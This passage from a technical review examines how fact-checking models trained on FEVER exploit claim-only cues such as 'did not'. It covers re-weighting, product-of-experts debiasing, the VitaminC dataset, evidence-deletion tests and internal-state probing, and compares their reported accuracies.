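For each phrase, the procedure finds the largest share held by any of the three labels, then chooses weights that minimise the sum of these shares plus the penalty. This lowered the REFUTED share for "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35. If 83 of 100 claims with "did not" are refuted and each keeps a weight of 1, the other 17 need a weight of about 9 each to reach that share. The model then learns much more from the few claims in which the phrase is misleading, but it also depends more on those few examples and any errors in them.

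Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered its accuracy on the development claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on the development claims. BERT's drop may be mostly due to chance. When Schuster and colleagues later repeated the training five times, re-weighting raised the average on the new pairs by 4.16 points with no loss on the development claims.

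Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a method called a product of experts. They trained a claim-only model alongside the main one, which saw both texts. During training, they multiplied the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

P(label) ∝ P_claim-only(label) × P_main(label)

Suppose a claim contains "did not". The claim-only model gives REFUTED a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each, while the main model is undecided at one third each. The product is also 0.8 for REFUTED. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so if the claim is refuted, the loss is 0.22. The main model's loss alone would be 1.10, so this example changes the main model less than it would have without the claim-only model. If the claim is actually supported, the loss rises to 2.30, and the main model has to use the evidence to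 outweigh the cue. After training, the researchers discard the claim-only model.

They also tested a simpler variant, debiased focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − q)², where q is the claim-only model's probability for the correct label. With the same numbers, the misleading claim gets about 20 times the weight of the refuted one.

Both methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the claim-only model with TinyBERT, a very small transformer that saw both texts. They expected its limited capacity to make it learn mainly shortcuts. TinyBERT scored 69.43% on the development claims but only 43.10% on the symmetric set. By the formula above, a model that ignored one of the texts would score 43.10% if it was right on 70.7% of the originals. TinyBERT's results are close to what such a model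 would produce, though a mixture of other errors could give the same total.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) instead trained a separate biased model for each label. Its result is the highest in this comparison:

| Source and training method | FEVER development claims | Symmetric test set |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, ordinary BERT, five runs | 85.85% | 57.46% |
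| Schuster and colleagues, re-weighted BERT, five runs | 85.95% | 61.62% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, ordinary BERT | 85.99% | 56.49% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss | 83.07% | 64.02% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts | 86.46% | 66.25% |
| Sanh and colleagues, ordinary BERT | 85.61% | 55.13% |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.97% | 59.95% |
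| Sanh and colleagues, the same plus ordinary loss | 85.29% | 57.86% |
| *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* | 85.6% | 68.1% |

The product of experts with a claim-only model gained almost 10 points with no apparent loss on the development claims. Sanh and colleagues' comparison table gives this model's development score as 84.46% instead of the 86.46% in the original paper, which makes the method appear to lose more accuracy on those claims than it did. Their own version lost 3.6 points on the development claims and gained 4.8 on the symmetric set.

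Small differences in the last column mean little. With 717 pairs, sampling alone gives a standard error of almost 2 points, and Sanh and colleagues' product of experts had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over six runs. The repository also has a later version of the set, with 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs, so papers may have used different examples.

A higher score on the new pairs also doesn't always mean better reading. A model that learned to reverse the claim cues could get every original wrong and still score 66.7% on the new pairs without using the evidence. The product of experts did not do this, since it was right on 86.46% of ordinary claims in the development set. If it did equally well on the originals, its accuracy on all 956 pairs would be about 71%, roughly 7 points above ordinary BERT's 64% but well below the 94% human agreement.

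Other methods change the training data or the prediction step. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), CrossAug generates negative claims and edits the evidence to create contrasting examples, and outperformed both re-weighting and the product of experts. CLEVER separately trains one model on the claim alone and another on the claim and evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's.

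*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (July 2026) reports that a detector based on a language model's internal representations scored about 0.51 on the symmetric set, where 0.5 is chance. We can learn little from this score about whether models read evidence. The paper describes the data as claims paired with edited copies that have the opposite label. But in the set's original design, every claim appears with both labels, so even a good detector should score at chance if it used only the claims.

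The same paper found explicit negation in only 22 of the 316 claims it used, and most pairs differed in a noun or a date. If those claims are typical, negation words can explain only a small part of the errors on the symmetric set, and models must also be failing to compare details such as names and dates.

### Real edits to Wikipedia

Writing four-way blocks by hand is slow, and Schuster and colleagues considered it too expensive for a training set. Wikipedia's editors already produce similar material when they correct or update a sentence. In Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, these edits are the basis of a dataset called VitaminC, built in four steps:

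1. The researchers collected about 200 million revisions of popular pages, pages linked from them and the pages used in FEVER.
2. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve a change of fact.
3. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of these, or 35%, as factual changes.
4. Writers produced two claims for each edit where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports.

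One edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Part of one claim written for this edit is that the Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, which the old sentence supports and the new one refutes. The claim doesn't repeat either figure. Writers were told to avoid copying phrases and values, so that supported claims would not share many more words with their evidence than refuted claims did with theirs.

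The edits produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Because real edits often involve changing numbers, the researchers added 163,180 pairs by applying the symmetric set's method to FEVER claims, bringing the total to 488,904. When an edit only added or removed information, the contrasting label could be NEI instead of REFUTED. The test set's real edits produced 17,306 supported pairs and 17,175 refuted or NEI pairs, so a model given only the claim can gain little by guessing whether it is supported.

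A model trained on FEVER changed its answer in only 56% of the contrasting cases, but adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. A model that saw only the claim would never change its answer, so even the model trained on FEVER alone often used the evidence. These figures count every change of answer, including changes from the right label to a wrong one, so they don't measure accuracy.

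Schuster and colleagues also report that training with VitaminC improved accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact verification, which uses examples written to expose weaknesses in fact-checking models. The benefit therefore extended beyond edits like those in VitaminC.

*R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that trains on VitaminC and uses FEVER only for evaluation. Because the system never trains on FEVER's unbalanced labels, it has less chance to learn that "did not" usually means REFUTED, so such cues are a less likely explanation for a good FEVER score. The system could still use stored facts, and the text supplied for FEVER's NEI claims could still reveal the label.

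FEVER 2.0, a 2019 follow-up competition, changed the claims instead. Participants wrote adversarial claims meant to make existing systems fail. These claims are useful for finding weaknesses, but a wrong answer can come from failed retrieval, unfamiliar wording or a difficult inference, as well as from ignoring the evidence. Schuster and colleagues also point out that examples collected this way depend on the models they were written to defeat. Keeping the claim fixed and slightly changing the evidence shows more directly whether the evidence affects the label.

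### Deleting part of the evidence

Deleting evidence, which should turn the correct answer into NEI, avoids having to invent a false fact.

Atanasova and colleagues deleted either whole sentences from the evidence or optional parts of a sentence, such as dates, numbers, adjectives and subordinate clauses, while keeping the remaining text grammatical. For example, in one FEVER claim Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, but in the evidence he discovered it in 1935. Without the date, the evidence still names the right person but no longer refutes the claim.

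They trained three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on FEVER, VitaminC and HOVER, then asked people whether the shortened evidence was still sufficient. They needed to ask because a deleted word may be irrelevant to the claim, in which case the model should keep its answer.

The models were best at recognising missing evidence when the deleted text was a date, but they were right in only 63% of those cases. They were right in 21% of cases when it was an adverb or similar modifier. These percentages combine results across models and datasets, so they do not measure performance on FEVER alone. Still, they show that a model can respond strongly to a change of topic but often fail to notice a missing detail.

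In the uranium example, a model could still reject the claim because 2005 seems too late for the discovery, but the remaining evidence does not justify that answer.

Training the models on examples with and without the deleted information raised F1 for recognising insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 points. It also raised F1 on the ordinary test sets by up to 2.6 points.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, the October 2026 study of shortened documents, provides results for a current language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The FEVER documents had 14.7 sentences on average, and the researchers asked the model whether each text supported a claim, before and after shortening it. For the first claim listed with each document, the results were:

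| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full document | 92% |
| A quarter of the sentences, chosen by the model as necessary for the claim | 92% |
| A quarter of the sentences, chosen at random | 56% |

Accuracy fell by 36 points only when text was deleted without regard to the claim, which usually removed the evidence. The second row shows that a short text is not a problem in itself.

The 56% is hard to interpret because the model could answer only yes or no. If the evidence for a refuted claim is missing, "no" is still the right answer to whether the text supports it. About 71% of the claims in these documents are supported and 29% refuted. Suppose that the evidence survives a quarter of the time, in which case the model is right 92% of the time, and that it otherwise always answers "no". Its accuracy would be:

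0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.29 = 0.45, or 45%

The actual figure is 11 points higher, perhaps because some alternative evidence survived or because the model used stored knowledge. The model's answers to supported claims are more informative. When random sentence deletion left at most a fifth of the important words in a claim's evidence, the model called only 26.8% of these claims supported, so in most cases it did not simply repeat stored knowledge.

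That share rose to 56.0% when a different program, LLMLingua-2, shortened the documents by deleting individual words. LLMLingua-2 tends to keep names and other informative words from across the document, which may have helped the model reconstruct or recall the fact. The way a researcher deletes evidence can therefore change how much a model appears to depend on it.

For the other claims in each document, the study's clearest comparison used two texts from that document with the same number of sentences, one with the claim's evidence and one without. Accuracy was 50.0 points higher with the evidence. A change of topic or a difference in length can't easily explain this gap.

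These results contrast with earlier work that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, in which large models tended to answer even when the text was insufficient. Different question formats may explain part of the contrast. When the evidence is missing, a model asked whether a passage supports a claim can reject the claim, while a model asked an open question has to decline to answer.

### Swapped evidence in a left-to-right model

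In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan looked for signs of evidence use in models' internal states. They trained two transformers on 50,000 FEVER examples to read each example and then generate its label. One was GPT-2, an early language model already trained on ordinary text, and the other was a small network with no previous training.

The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier, called a head, to predict the label from the model's internal states. They averaged the states over a chosen part of the input, which they call pooling, and used the result as the head's input. For the network trained from scratch, the results were:

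| States given to the head | Head's accuracy | Accuracy of the generated label | Head follows the swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Claim only | 98.4% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Evidence only | 44.0% | 81.2% | 39.0% |

Ananthula and Kumarappan interpret the high scores as a sign that the model used the claim text instead of the evidence. They regard evidence-only pooling as the better test of evidence use, despite its lower accuracy.

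The order of the input undermines this interpretation. The model received the evidence first, then the claim, then the label. In a left-to-right transformer, the state at each word can include information from every earlier word, so the states over the claim can contain a comparison with the evidence. Even if only those states are averaged, the head can still receive information about the evidence.

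Evidence-only pooling uses states that the model computes before it reaches the claim, so they cannot contain any comparison between the two texts. The head's 44.0% accuracy therefore measures how well the evidence alone predicts the label. The same model generated the right label 81.2% of the time after reading both texts.

A small network with no previous training is also unlikely to have scored 98.4% from the claims alone, because it would have had to beat Schuster and colleagues' claim-only BERT by almost 37 points.

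The 96.0% in the last column supports the same conclusion, but not decisively, because the standard swap could replace the claim along with the evidence. A model that read only the new claim could then follow the new label. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test that kept the claim fixed. With whole-sequence pooling, the head followed the swapped label in 98.2% of cases and kept the original one in 1.4%. A model that used only the claim would have kept the original label every time. The researchers did not report a result for claim-only pooling in this test, on the grounds that the head does not average over evidence words. But the test would still have been informative because of the input order.

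The results for GPT-2 show less sign that it used the evidence. With the claim fixed and claim-only pooling, the head predicted the swapped label in 33.8% of cases and the original label in 46.0%. GPT-2 may have relied more on the claim. The swapped evidence may also have often failed to settle the claim, in which case a model that read the evidence well might predict neither of these labels.

With evidence-only pooling, GPT-2's head followed the swapped label in 45.8% of cases. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this higher rate as a sign of genuine sensitivity to the evidence, but the head's ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 44.1%. A classifier that cannot see the claim would be expected to have similar rates, because moving the evidence to another claim doesn't change its input.

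The smaller network's near-perfect scores also need an explanation, because they are well above the 88.93% that RoBERTa, a larger model pretrained on a great deal of text, reached with evidence. The averaged states might have included the label, or the training and evaluation examples might have overlapped. Until someone rules out such a leak, the 98.2% is strong evidence against a claim-only explanation but weak evidence that the network could check a fact.
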